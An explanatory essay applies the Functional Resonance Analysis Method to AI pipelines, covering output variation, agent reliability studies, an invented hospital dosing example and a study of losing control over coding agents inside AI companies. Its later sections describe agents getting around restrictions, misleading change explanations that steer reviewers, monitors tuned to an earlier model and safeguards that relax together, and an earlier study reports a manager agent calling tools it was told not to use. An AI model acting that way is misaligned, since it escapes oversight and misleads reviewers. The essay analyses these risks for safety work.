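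Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, which began Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 texts were the same.

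The repair made the model slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the repair and 42 after some improvement. Thinking Machines had not yet put much effort into speed, so the slowdown may well shrink.

Both statements about Feynman's birthplace are true, and the count of eighty distinct texts doesn't show whether any of them contained a mistake. The experiment used one prompt and covered only the model. It is useful for FRAM mainly because it shows that traffic from unrelated customers can affect the wording of the clinic's reply, a coupling few analysts would think to draw.

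### Tools

A tool call usually goes over a network to software with its own workload and maintenance. The reply may take longer at busy times, and the pipeline stops waiting after a set period (a time-out). The pipeline may then try again, or the model may carry on as if the tool had found nothing, so that a late reply has the same effect as a wrong one. Many systems also save time by reusing a stored copy of a recent reply. The copy has the right format and was correct when stored, but the facts may since have changed.

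Agents cope fairly well with obvious faults. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models on 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which called for web browsing and work with files, and on 26 simulated airline customer service requests from another benchmark, τ-bench. When they injected faults into the tools with a probability of 20%, most models did nearly as well as before. Changing the format of the tools' replies, for instance from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", also did little harm.

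These scores compare average accuracy with and without the changes, so they have the same weakness as the averages in the passage-order experiments. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) instead counted the tasks that an agent solved in all three runs. The agents operated a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the computer's environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's share of tasks solved every time fell from 61% to 56%. GPT-5's fell from 45% to 42%, which may be chance, and Kimi 2.5's barely changed.

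Old data is harder for an agent to handle than a fault. The agent can try again after an error message, but a stock level from this morning looks just like a current one. Rabanser and colleagues tested faults and format changes, but not old data. In the closest measurement, by Huwiler and colleagues, models often answered from valid passages that came from the wrong release.

### Agents

An agent makes many choices in a row, so two runs have more chances to diverge. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in a standard set of computer tasks. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so it solved about 42% on some runs and failed them on others.

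The variation was concentrated in particular tasks. In a separate set of runs, the same agent succeeded about 58% of the time. If every task had had the same 58% chance of success on each attempt, the agent would have solved only about 0.4% of them ten times in a row. Instead, it could nearly always do many of the tasks and hardly ever do others, with a large group in between. An operator could learn a good deal by identifying the tasks in that middle group.

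Sampling explains only part of this variation. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues took three smaller models, set the temperature to zero and made the arithmetic independent of how requests were batched. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18% for one model and from 15% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22% to 17% for the third, a Qwen model. Removing randomness can make an agent fail consistently as well as succeed consistently. Even with these settings, the Qwen model succeeded in 29% of its runs but solved only 17% of tasks every time, so something other than sampling was still varying.

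Vague instructions were a larger cause. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to make the criteria for success explicit, the share that GPT-5 solved in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%. Claude improved from 61% to 67%, and Kimi from 36% to 38%. The researchers used the grading program to guide their rewriting, so the agents got more help than most users would give. Still, some of the agents' apparent unreliability came from their input, as with a vague medication order.

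Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all 15 models. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The amount of text and computing they used also varied a lot, especially on the open-ended GAIA questions.

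The models in this study came out between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over that period, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, so newer models may still have the same problem.

A small study at IBM shows variation in how agents reached a result rather than in the result itself. Fournier, Limonad and David, in *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025), built a calculator out of three agents: a manager, one that broke a sum into steps and one that did the arithmetic with software tools. They gave it the same sum, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, 290 times and reconstructed the runs from the logs. They had instructed the manager to delegate the work and never call the tools, but it called them in most runs. Occasionally the model added parentheses to the sum, which had none, and the calculating agent used a tool to evaluate them.

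The researchers first gave the manager an empty list of tools, which reduced the problem but did not end it. They then made the instructions much stricter, and after that only the calculating agent used the tools. This is an easy way to make an agent more repeatable, though the study used a toy program and one model.

Fournier and colleagues also worked out how many runs it takes to notice a rare route. If a route occurs with probability p, the chance of missing it in n runs is (1 − p)^n. It therefore takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a route that occurs once in a hundred. Five or ten repetitions, as in the other two studies, can show that an agent is inconsistent but will miss most of its unusual behaviour.

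Unlike experiments on search, experiments on agents run a model and its tools together. Their results therefore include some combined variation, but it is hard to tell how much each part contributed. They also stop before the output reaches a human reviewer.

### Human reviewers

Two reviewers can be equally good at spotting problems and still make different decisions. One nurse returns any draft that makes her uneasy, while another returns only those with a definite mistake. A nurse's standard may also change during the day. If 120 drafts arrive in a four-hour shift, she has two minutes for each, and if 240 arrive, she has one. She can keep up by checking fewer things in each draft, or check everything and let the replies go out late.

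AI also introduces automation bias, people's tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when they could tell that it is wrong. This is partly a reasonable response to experience. If one draft in 200 contains a dangerous mistake, a nurse who approves every draft after a quick glance will be right 199 times out of 200, and she may work for weeks without any sign that she is checking too lightly. In FRAM's terms, this is an ordinary adjustment to limited time, and it seems more sensible as the model improves.

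Rabanser and colleagues say that human review has let people use coding assistants despite their inconsistency. That is plausible, but their experiments had no reviewers, so they don't show how well review catches errors. One of their results suggests that an agent's stated confidence may give reviewers little help in deciding what to check. They had the agent rate its confidence after each task. In recent models, the average rating was closer to the actual success rate. But on the GAIA questions, the ratings did not get noticeably better at distinguishing successes from failures, and in some of the newest models they got worse. A nurse who carefully read only the low-confidence drafts could therefore miss many of the bad ones.

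Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how much the precision of a review matters. They used a language model to simulate a user who responds to failed attempts, and let the agent try again up to five times. GPT-5's success rate rose from 58% to 65% when the simulated user reported only that an attempt had failed, and to 73% when it also explained what was wrong. For Kimi, the corresponding figures were 51%, 62% and 73%. But the simulated user had the marking criteria, knew which attempts had failed and never got tired, whereas a real reviewer has to notice the failure first.

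Even people with time to check carefully miss errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, including mistakes in the answer key.

A clinic could measure its own reviewers fairly easily by giving the same drafts to several nurses and comparing their decisions. It could then slip some of those drafts into the queue again on a busy afternoon to see whether each nurse made the same decision. It could also add a few drafts with deliberate mistakes to see how often the nurses catch them, though it would have to intercept those drafts before they reached a patient. These tests too would measure only one part of the pipeline, so they would not show whether the nurses miss mistakes on the same afternoons that the search returns old guidelines.

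### Ordinary variation or defect?

A crashed server or a corrupted index is clearly a defect. Most of the variation above is harder to classify, and the researchers who measured it differ on what counts as a defect.

Thinking Machines takes the strictest view, arguing that engineers too readily excuse small numerical differences because models are random anyway, and that they should find the cause and remove it. It has some evidence that such differences can do harm. In one experiment, the software that generated a model's practice answers and the software that trained it computed slightly different probabilities, and training collapsed partway through. Training ran smoothly when the arithmetic was identical, but it also ran smoothly with a statistical correction that left the differences in place.

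Fournier and colleagues judge variation by what the developer specified. If the instructions allow a choice, the variation is intended, and if they don't, the developer should tighten them. This rule is practical but depends on a clear specification. In their calculator, the manager's instructions prohibited using the tools, but the program's settings gave those tools to the whole group of agents. One could call the manager's behaviour unintended variation in the model or a configuration mistake by the people who set it up.

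Rabanser and colleagues judge variation by what the output is used for. Someone looking for ideas wants different suggestions each time, but two airline customers with the same claim to a refund should get the same decision. This approach suits FRAM best, because Hollnagel also rates an output by the needs of the function that receives it. The same behaviour can therefore be acceptable in one pipeline and a defect in another.

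People could reasonably disagree about whether the clinic's search was broken. The clinic may need to keep old guidelines to explain its past advice. If it required the search to return only current editions, returning an old one is a defect. If nobody set that requirement, the search worked as designed, and an engineer who tests it will find nothing to repair.

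## How can acceptable variation in several parts add up to harm?

Ordinary variation can cause harm when one variation is safe only if another is absent. This harm happens often when something makes the variations occur together. An invented example can show both effects because all its rules and probabilities are known.

### A dose of a drug that the kidneys clear

The hospital, the drug and the figures in this example are invented. The kidneys clear the drug from the body, so the full dose would build up to a harmful level in a patient with weak kidneys, who needs a smaller dose. A laboratory calculates a kidney score from a blood sample, and a lower score means weaker kidneys. When a doctor asks about a dose, the hospital's AI assistant looks up the guideline, fetches the patient's score and drafts advice. A pharmacist reviews the draft before it goes to the ward.

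The hospital is switching to a new edition of the guideline. The old edition reduces the dose when the score is below 30, and the new one when it is below 45. Both are valid during the switch because some wards have not yet trained their staff on the new edition. The assistant is allowed to use scores up to 24 hours old, since most patients' scores hardly change in a day.

A FRAM analyst might describe the functions like this:

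| Function | Input | Other aspects | Output | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve guidance | Doctor's question | Control: the rule that either edition is valid | Passage with the dosing limit | Control for drafting |
| Fetch the laboratory value | Doctor's question | Control: the 24-hour rule | Kidney score | Precondition for drafting |
| Draft advice | Doctor's question | Precondition: kidney score. Control: dosing limit | Draft that recommends a dose | Input to the review |
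| Review by a pharmacist | Draft | Resource: the patient's laboratory record. Control: points to check. Time: deadline for answering the ward | Approved or corrected advice | Input to giving the drug |
| Set review policy | None described | None described | Rules on editions, the age of scores, and reviews | Control for retrieving, fetching and reviewing; time for reviewing |

Setting the policy is a background function, and the other four are foreground functions. A complete model would also need functions that supply the doctor's question and the laboratory record, and one for giving the drug.

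One patient's score is 28 this morning and was 32 yesterday. At 28, both editions call for a reduced dose. The dose in the draft depends on which edition the search returns and which score the assistant fetches:

| | This morning's score (28) | Yesterday's score (32) |
|---|---|---|
| Old edition (reduce below 30) | Reduced dose | Full dose |
| New edition (reduce below 45) | Reduced dose | Reduced dose |

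The old edition is safe with this morning's score, and the new edition is safe with yesterday's, because its limit of 45 leaves plenty of room for a score that is a few points out of date. Only the old edition with yesterday's score leads to the full dose. It is hard to say which of the two was the mistake, since the hospital allows both and either would have been harmless without the other.

The pharmacist could still catch the wrong dose, so the accident requires two more variations. The draft gives the score as 32 without saying it is from yesterday, and the hospital's template doesn't require the date. The pharmacist usually opens the patient's laboratory record, but the policy leaves this to her judgement. Today she reads only the draft because she has a long queue. She finds nothing wrong with it, because 32 is above the limit in a valid edition. In this example, she would have looked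 up the new score if the draft had included the date, and she would have seen it anyway in a review of the usual length. The wrong dose therefore reaches the ward only if all four variations occur.

Testing could easily miss this. Each of the four functions either varies or does not, which makes 16 combinations, and the wrong dose reaches the ward only when all four vary. An engineer who starts from the normal case and varies one function at a time tests five combinations, and the ward gets the right dose in each. Adding every pair and every set of three brings the total to 15, still without a wrong dose on the ward. An engineer who inspected the drafts before the review would find the problem among the pairs, because two variations are enough to make a draft wrong. Carlucci and colleagues examined their coding agent by asking what happens when several upstream functions are at the acceptable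 end of their range together. Asking the same question at this hospital leads directly to the combination in which all four functions vary.

### How often the variations coincide

Suppose each of the four variations occurs in 5% of cases. If they are independent, so that one makes the others neither more nor less likely, the chance that all four coincide is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00000625,

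or about 6 in a million. At 100 questions a day, the hospital would see this roughly once in four years. Harm also requires a patient whose score has fallen below 30 since the day before. If that is true of one patient in a hundred, the hospital can expect a wrong dose about once in 440 years, and its safety committee could reasonably turn to other matters.

Now suppose that 10% of cases arise when the hospital is under heavy load. Each variation then occurs in 41% of those cases and in 1% of the rest. The average for each is the same as before:

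0.10 × 0.41 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.05.

But the chance that all four coincide is now

0.10 × 0.41⁴ + 0.90 × 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0028,

or about 2.8 in a thousand. This is some 450 times the earlier figure, and the hospital can expect about one wrong dose a year. A monthly report on the average performance of each part would look identical in the two situations.

The gap widens with the number of variations that have to coincide:

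| Variations that coincide | Independent (per million cases) | Driven by load (per million cases) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old edition and yesterday's score | 2,500 | 16,900 | 7 |
| Both of these and a draft without the date | 125 | 6,900 | 55 |
| All four | 6 | 2,800 | 450 |

The date in the draft and the full review are the hospital's safeguards against the dangerous pair. If the variations are independent, the two safeguards together stop all but one in 400 of the dangerous pairs. If load drives the variations, about one in six gets through. Each safeguard works 95% of the time in both situations, but under load-driven variation the safeguards are more likely to be missing when a dangerous pair occurs.

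Load also raises the share of cases in which nothing varies, from 81% to 88%, because the variations cluster in busy periods and the rest of the day has fewer of them. This share is a common measure of performance, and a hospital that used it would record an improvement while the danger grew.

These figures depend on how strongly load affects each part. If heavy load raised the chance of each variation only to 14%, against 4% at other times, the average would still be 5% and all four would coincide in about 41 cases per million. That is between six and seven times the figure for fully independent variations, which still matters but is much less alarming. The calculation also assumes that the variations are independent at any given level of load. If a busy period brings in sicker patients, whose scores fall faster, harm would be more frequent than calculated.

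The hospital can check whether the variations are independent by logging the edition and the age of the score for every question, then counting how often the old edition and yesterday's score occur together. In a thousand cases, or ten days' work, it should find two or three such pairs if the variations are independent and about 17 if load drives them as strongly as in the main calculation. It can't tell the difference from separate averages for the search and the laboratory system, however long it collects them.

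The same arithmetic applies outside FRAM. Reliability engineers have long allowed for common causes, such as a flood that disables both a pump and its backup, and can include them in a fault tree. But they usually apply the idea to failures, so they could overlook an old but valid edition, which a FRAM analysis would include. The calculation also gives a concrete example of Hollnagel's claim that the coincidences behind an accident have a pattern, which here is that everything responds to load.

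### How load could affect all four parts

Suppose most of the day's questions arrive during the morning ward rounds. The search slows down and times out, so the assistant uses stored passages that predate the new edition. The laboratory system is also slow because it is processing the morning's blood samples, so the assistant uses the score it saved yesterday. To clear the queue, the software shortens the drafts, and the model omits details such as dates. The pharmacist receives twice as many drafts an hour as usual and stops opening the laboratory records.

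Each of these adjustments keeps the answers on time and is within the hospital's rules. Different people made them, probably in different years. The engineer who chose the search time-out had no reason to ask how a pharmacist copes with a queue.

An analyst who follows only the couplings in the table of functions could miss the connection. The table links the search to the draft and the draft to the review, but it does not link the search to the laboratory system or include load. The analyst would have to add a function such as "schedule the ward rounds", whose output limits the time available to the other four.

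Once the model includes load, the analyst can compare remedies. Spreading out the ward rounds to halve the number of cases under heavy load would cut the coincidences by about half, to 1,400 per million. Bringing in a second pharmacist at busy times, so that short reviews stayed at 1% throughout the day, would cut them to about 69 per million, even with the other three parts varying as much as before. Protecting one function from the shared cause can therefore prevent more coincidences than a large reduction in the cause.

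Slater and Kunzler (2025), in *Using FRAM to Model and Improve AI-Human Interactions in Legal Contract Checking*, estimated the effect of shared stress on another AI pipeline. A lawyer drafts a contract, an AI system flags missing clauses and risky wording, and lawyers then filter its suggestions, revise the contract and give final approval. They assigned probabilities of error to these functions and estimated that, in ideal conditions, about 8% of contracts would contain an error. With tight deadlines, tired reviewers and a model whose performance had drifted, the estimate rose to 26.1%. Extra senior review, stricter rules for filtering the suggestions and audits by colleagues lowered the estimate to 12%.

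Slater and Kunzler conclude that the risk comes from the dynamics of the system rather than from anyone's incompetence. Their figures are weak evidence for this because they chose the inputs themselves, and because raising every function's error rate would raise the total even if no function affected another. Still, they changed conditions across the whole pipeline at once, which is closer to a real busy week than testing the AI system alone.

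### Scoring each coupling

Hollnagel's method has no arithmetic for combining variations, and other researchers have tried to supply some. Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino (2017), in *A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)*, calculate a score for each coupling:

score = V_T × V_P × a_T × a_P × e

V_T rates the timing of the upstream output, and V_P rates its precision. The factors a_T and a_P show whether that timing and precision amplify or damp the downstream function's variability, and e represents working conditions.

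| Term | Possible values |
|---|---|
| V_T (timing) | 1 on time, 2 too early, 3 too late, 4 not at all |
| V_P (precision) | 1 precise, 2 acceptable, 3 imprecise, 4 wrong |
| a_T and a_P (effect downstream) | 0.5 damping, 1 no effect, 2 amplifying |
| e (conditions) | 1 to 4 |

To find e, the analyst lists the conditions that could matter, such as workload or training. The analyst rates each one 1, 2 or 4 for how much variability it causes in the scenario, and gives it a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how strongly it affects the function. The analyst then multiplies each rating by its weight and averages the products over all the listed conditions. This average is e, unless it is below 1, in which case e is 1. Because one condition can affect many functions, the method can represent a shared cause such as load.

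A function's performance varies, so Patriarca and colleagues use probabilities instead of fixed ratings. For an output that is typically on time, the timing rating is 1 with 70% probability, 2 with 15%, 3 with 10% and 4 with 5%. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 1,000 times with randomly drawn ratings, and call a coupling critical if more than 5% of the runs give a score above 24. An output would score exactly 24 if it were too late (3) and only acceptable (2), with an amplifying effect (2), in conditions that doubled the result (2).

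The researchers applied the method to runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. Three experts supplied the ratings for a model with 24 functions, and the researchers compared six scenarios. One coupling linked the radio communication between pilot and controller to the moment when an aircraft starts to cross the runway. None of this coupling's scores exceeded 24 in the mildest scenario, but 27.5% did in the next four scenarios and 77% did in the last, which combined a controller in poor condition with a disruption such as a blackout.

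Patriarca and colleagues therefore recommended monitoring whether pilots and controllers use standard phrases and full call signs. This is sensible, though the three experts might well have recommended it without a simulation. The researchers acknowledge that real data could help validate the method. A companion paper, *FRAM to assess performance variability in everyday work* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2017), used the same approach for railways, again with distributions based on experts' judgement.

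### The scores for the dose example

The accident at the invented hospital involves four couplings: from the guideline to the draft, from the kidney score to the draft, from the draft to the review, and from the review to giving the drug. In each, the upstream output is on time (1) and acceptable (2). If the timing has no effect downstream (1), the lack of precision amplifies variability (2), and workload is the only condition on the list, each coupling scores 1 × 2 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 4 on a quiet day. On a busy day, when workload has the highest rating and strongly affects every function, each scores 16. This is below 24, so none of the couplings is critical, even though the patient gets the full dose under these conditions.

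The result changes if the analyst uses the airport study's probabilities for outputs that are typically on time and acceptable. Each coupling then exceeds 24 in 0.25% of runs on a quiet day and in about 32% on a busy day. All four couplings become critical on busy days and form what Patriarca and colleagues call a critical path, from the search and the laboratory system to the patient. This result would rightly lead an analyst to examine busy days and the whole chain.

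However, the warning comes from probabilities borrowed from the airport study, where an output that is typically acceptable is imprecise in 20% of cases and wrong in another 5%. At the invented hospital, no output is ever worse than acceptable. With the hospital's own probabilities, the score never exceeds 16, which is below the threshold of 24, so the method raises no alarm. That threshold also comes from the airport study, and there is no particular reason it should suit a hospital.

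Because of the averaging in e, adding an irrelevant condition lowers its value even when the hospital is just as busy. Suppose the analyst adds staff training to the list of conditions and gives it a weight of 0 because it has no effect on these functions. The value of e on a busy day falls from 4 to 2, and the share of scores above 24 falls from 32% to 8%. After a second irrelevant condition is added, the share is below 2% and the couplings no longer count as critical.

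Multiplying the ratings assumes that they are true quantities, so that "too late" is three times as bad as "on time". It also ranks a late but acceptable draft (3 × 2 = 6) as worse than a punctual but wrong one (1 × 4 = 4), although for a dose of medicine the wrong one is plainly worse. *Systemic Risk Analysis of Complex Socio-Technical Systems from the Safety-II Perspective* (Mohsendokht, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by combining timing and precision in a table, where a faulty output is highly variable whenever it arrives and a late but acceptable one is only moderately variable.

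The score doesn't depend on the limits of 30 and 45. The four couplings would get the same scores for a patient who was in no danger, with a kidney score of 80 on both days. Since the method scores each coupling separately, it also doesn't estimate how often all four variations occur together. The scores can help an analyst decide where to look first, but they can't show whether a particular combination is dangerous.

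Bellini, Ceravolo and Nesi (2017) define a downstream function's variability rate as the amount of upstream variability it can absorb without its own output becoming much more variable. They used this rate to study an urban transport system during a flash flood, relying on experts' judgements where they lacked data. At the invented hospital, the drafting function can absorb a day-old score when it has the new edition but not when it has the old one. A single variability rate for drafting would therefore be too low for the new edition or too high for the old one.

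### Equations and probabilities

An analyst can include the dosing limits by using actual quantities instead of ratings. *Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hill and Slater, 2024) describes an extension of the FRAM Model Visualiser in which couplings carry values and functions contain equations. In its kettle example, one function supplies 1,000 watts of power, another a kilogram of water at 20°C, and a third a heating time of 300 seconds. The function "to boil water" combines these values and passes on water at 91.7°C, a temperature the next function could use to calculate the quality of the tea.

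For the dose example, the search would supply a limit of 30 or 45, and the laboratory system would supply a score and its age. The drafting function would reduce the dose if the score was below the limit. The analyst could then repeat the run with randomly drawn editions, scores and load levels, and count how often a patient who should not have the full dose received it. Hill and Slater also let a function wait until a condition is met, so the analyst could test a rule that makes the assistant wait for a new score whenever the old one is within five points of the limit. Such a model distinguishes the one dangerous pair from the three safe ones, but only because the analyst already knows the dosing rules and has written them into it.

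Slater and Hill (2025), in *An "Intelligent" FMV, (FRAM Model Visualiser) for Estimating Probabilities of Outcomes*, use the same software to calculate a probability that the whole system succeeds. A function succeeds if all the aspects it needs are present and it then works properly itself:

P_success = P_1 × P_2 × … × P_n × P_own

P_1 to P_n are the probabilities that each of the n aspects is present, and P_own is the probability that the function works when they all are. The result becomes the probability of one of the next function's aspects, and the calculation repeats to the end of the model.

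If each of the hospital's four functions works as intended 95% of the time, the probability that all four do is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The other 19% includes every case in which at least one function varied, and nearly all of those are harmless. Slater and Hill remark, with a question mark, that multiplying the probabilities of failure gives very different figures. Multiplying the four 5% probabilities gives the chance that all four functions vary, about 6 in a million, which is the relevant figure if people are hurt only when every safeguard is missing. If any single lapse is enough to hurt someone, the relevant figure is the 19% chance that at least one function varies.

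Both calculations assume that the functions vary independently. If load drove the variations, 19% would still be a tolerable estimate of the true figure, 12%, but 6 in a million would be too low by a factor of 450. Analysts should therefore be especially wary of simple multiplication when estimating how often several safeguards are missing together.

Slater and Hill add a threshold below which a function does not activate. In their demonstration with four safety barriers, the sequence stopped partway when they required every aspect to have at least a 90% probability of being present. This threshold is hard to interpret as a description of work, because a pharmacist responds to the draft in front of her, however often such drafts are right.

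A Bayesian network could represent both the dangerous pair and the shared cause. It is a diagram of variables, each with a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. Load would influence all four variations, and the table for the draft would show a wrong dose when the old edition is used with yesterday's score. Mohsendokht and colleagues combine FRAM with Bayesian networks in a study of a seaport and criticise some earlier studies for treating dependent functions as independent.

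However, they fill in the tables with a shortcut called Noisy-MAX, because full tables quickly become very large. In Noisy-MAX, each influence acts separately, and the output is as variable as the worst single contribution. Noisy-MAX can't reproduce the dose example, in which neither the old edition nor yesterday's score does harm alone. The analyst would have to notice that the combination matters and fill in that table by hand.

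All these calculations need numbers that few FRAM studies collect. Luijcks, Bazuin and colleagues (2026), in *Building a functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) in healthcare*, reviewed 68 studies and found that 45 at least partly described how the functions vary. Only 30 also discussed how the variations combine. Slater and Hill suggest typical values from industrial safety, such as a 0.3% probability that a person omits a step in a procedure, and advise users to adapt them. That figure is weak evidence of how often a pharmacist skips the laboratory record when an AI system has written a confidently worded draft.

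An AI pipeline should be easier to measure than most workplaces, because its software can record, for every question, the edition, the age of the score, the text of the draft and the length of the queue. The review is the hardest part to measure, because the software can record whether the pharmacist opened the laboratory record and how long she had the draft on her screen, but not how carefully she read it.

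## What did FRAM find about AI coding agents inside an AI company?

Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to find four ways in which people at an AI company could lose control of a coding agent while every safeguard worked as designed. The same pressures can loosen several safeguards at once. An upgrade can leave the monitoring tuned to the previous model. Agent-written code can become the standard for reviewing and testing later code, and the agent's explanation of a change can steer the person reviewing it. The researchers worked from public documents and could not check whether any of this happens. Other work from 2026 supports parts of their argument about loosened safeguards and upgrades, but gives less support to the rest.

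The researchers use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. They studied agents inside AI companies because these agents may be able to edit the code that trains and tests AI models, possibly including their own.

### A company assembled from public documents

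Carlucci and colleagues modelled an invented company, which they based on the published safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, those companies' accounts of how they monitor their own agents, and Californian and European law. They assumed it had reasonable safeguards. A person reviews the agent's code before it enters the shared codebase, and usually has to approve any command outside a permitted list. At least some agents run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can reach. AI monitors read agents' session records and pass a few dozen cases a week to human analysts.

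Hollnagel designed FRAM to model work-as-done, but the researchers acknowledge that they modelled work-as-imagined. A company's policy may require a person to review every change, but it doesn't show whether the review took twenty minutes or twenty seconds. Some of the documents show more of what actually happened than an ordinary procedure would, since they record gaps in the monitoring and occasions when agents got around their restrictions.

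The assumption about human review is no longer true of at least one company. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase, and that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Clinton writes that the company now reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. AI reviewers handle much of the rest, and people check a sample of their approvals.

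Outsiders may be able to get closer to work-as-done. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents working inside AI companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

### Six functions and one crowded decision

The FRAM model has four foreground functions and two background functions. A developer submits code as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others review before it enters the codebase.

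| Function | Who or what performs it | Main outputs | How the outputs vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop software using the agent | Developer | Task instructions, approvals of single actions, pull request | Instructions may be precise or vague, and approvals careful or automatic |
| Generate and execute code changes | Agent and the software it runs on | Code, an explanation of it, logs | Code may be correct or subtly wrong, and the explanation accurate or misleading |
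| Integrate changes into the codebase | Automated tests, AI reviewer, human reviewer | Updated codebase, running software | Review may be careful or cursory |
| Monitor agent activity | AI monitor and human analyst | Risk score | The score may miss new behaviour, flag harmless behaviour or arrive late |
| Provide infrastructure | Platform engineers | Computing power, network access, logging tools | Treated as stable |
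| Set policies and permissions | Safety team, managers, security staff | Agent's standing instructions, permissions, review rules, alert thresholds | Treated as stable, except in the analysis of relaxing safeguards |

Carlucci and colleagues pay most attention to the reviewer's decision to accept or reject a change, which requires combining material from four sources. The developer supplies the pull request, which contains the agent's code and explanation. The policy function supplies the review rules, and the monitor supplies a risk score.

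The four sources don't seem fully independent, though the researchers call them that. The agent's work reaches the reviewer only through the developer, and the policy function shapes what the developer, the agent and the monitor do. If the policies become laxer, all four foreground functions change at once and in the same direction.

Another weakness is that the monitor scores a session's risk only after the session has ended, when the change may already be in the codebase. In FRAM's terms, the score is then a control that arrives too late, because it can still prompt someone to reverse the change but cannot inform the decision to accept it.

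The model is deliberately simple. It combines the tests, the AI reviewer, the human reviewer and the release of the software into one function, although one of these could easily catch what another missed. It also leaves out deadlines and reviewers' time, though the researchers cite both when they explain why review becomes hasty. An analyst would need to add functions that supply both, like the function for ward rounds in the dose example.

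The model as published would not run in the FRAM Model Interpreter at the default settings, because the developer's function needs the agent's code as its input, while the agent's function needs the developer's instructions. An analyst could easily break this loop, but would then have to choose an instantiation, such as a small change that a reviewer accepts on a busy day before the monitor has scored it. Carlucci and colleagues describe tendencies over weeks and months and do not follow a single change through the model.

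### Why the agent could not count as ordinary technology

FRAM's default is to treat technology as always precise and on time. If the coding agent were treated this way, three of the four patterns would not appear in the analysis, because they depend on the agent making mistakes, giving misleading explanations or behaving differently after an upgrade.

Carlucci and colleagues therefore treated the agent as variable in the way FRAM expects people to be, with frequent, large variations that depend on circumstances. They didn't measure this variability, but the experiments on agents described earlier support their view.

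The human category does not fit well either, since an agent doesn't get tired or stressed. The researchers instead traced its variability to limits on the model's ability, sampling, training goals that may conflict with security, and a tendency to help that can override caution. They also noted that an agent works at machine speed and lacks a human colleague's situational awareness and accountability. That speed can affect the next function, because people who receive plausible code within seconds may feel little need to study it.

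They applied the override unevenly. In describing the review function, they group the AI reviewer with automated tests and security scanners, whose precision they call relatively stable. But the AI reviewer is also a language model, and could miss a defect on one run that it would catch on another. An extension of FRAM that covers functions like the coding agent should also cover reviewers and monitors built from the same kind of model.

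### From couplings to patterns

The researchers found the patterns by asking, for each notable feature of the diagram, how acceptable variations upstream might combine. This question is much more likely to uncover cases where variations amplify each other than cases where the monitor or a second reviewer damps them.

The researchers used a language model to help identify couplings and suggest candidate patterns. They warn that this can skew which patterns an analyst considers, and they call the results candidates rather than a complete list. The concern is reasonable because overtrust in automation and the slow relaxation of safeguards are familiar themes in safety research, so a language model could suggest them without any diagram.

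They dropped two candidates. One involved information leaving the company as a side effect of the agent's work, which they judged unrealistic under the safeguards they had assumed. The other was a gradual decline in the software that runs the safeguards, which turned out to be an ordinary software quality issue.

The surviving patterns about upgrades, agent-written code and explanations follow from particular couplings in the diagram. The pattern of relaxing safeguards needs more than the diagram contains. For this one, the researchers moved the policy function to the foreground, as FRAM allows, but their table still lists only its outputs, and the model doesn't include the pressures that are supposed to make the policies change.

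### Safeguards that relax together

Suppose an agent sometimes deletes a security check because the check looks redundant. A monitoring rule flags such deletions, but it has only produced false alarms, so an analyst removes the rule. A team with a deadline gets an exception that lets the agent edit more of the codebase without asking. The number of changes doubles while the review rules stay the same, so reviewers give each change about half as much attention. Everyone has acted sensibly, but a deletion that three safeguards might once have stopped now gets through fairly easily.

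Carlucci and colleagues call this correlated control drift. The adjustments move in the same direction because they respond to the same things, such as pressure to produce more, weariness with false alarms, and trust that grows while nothing goes wrong. As in the dose example, the adjustments have a common cause, but here it acts over months rather than on a busy morning.

The best evidence concerns code reviewers. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590, though not everyone answered every question. Since AI began writing code there, 56% had found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews, and 22% had found it easier. Some 47% said they more often reviewed a change less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. People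 who used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, perhaps because they turned to it when their review queues grew.

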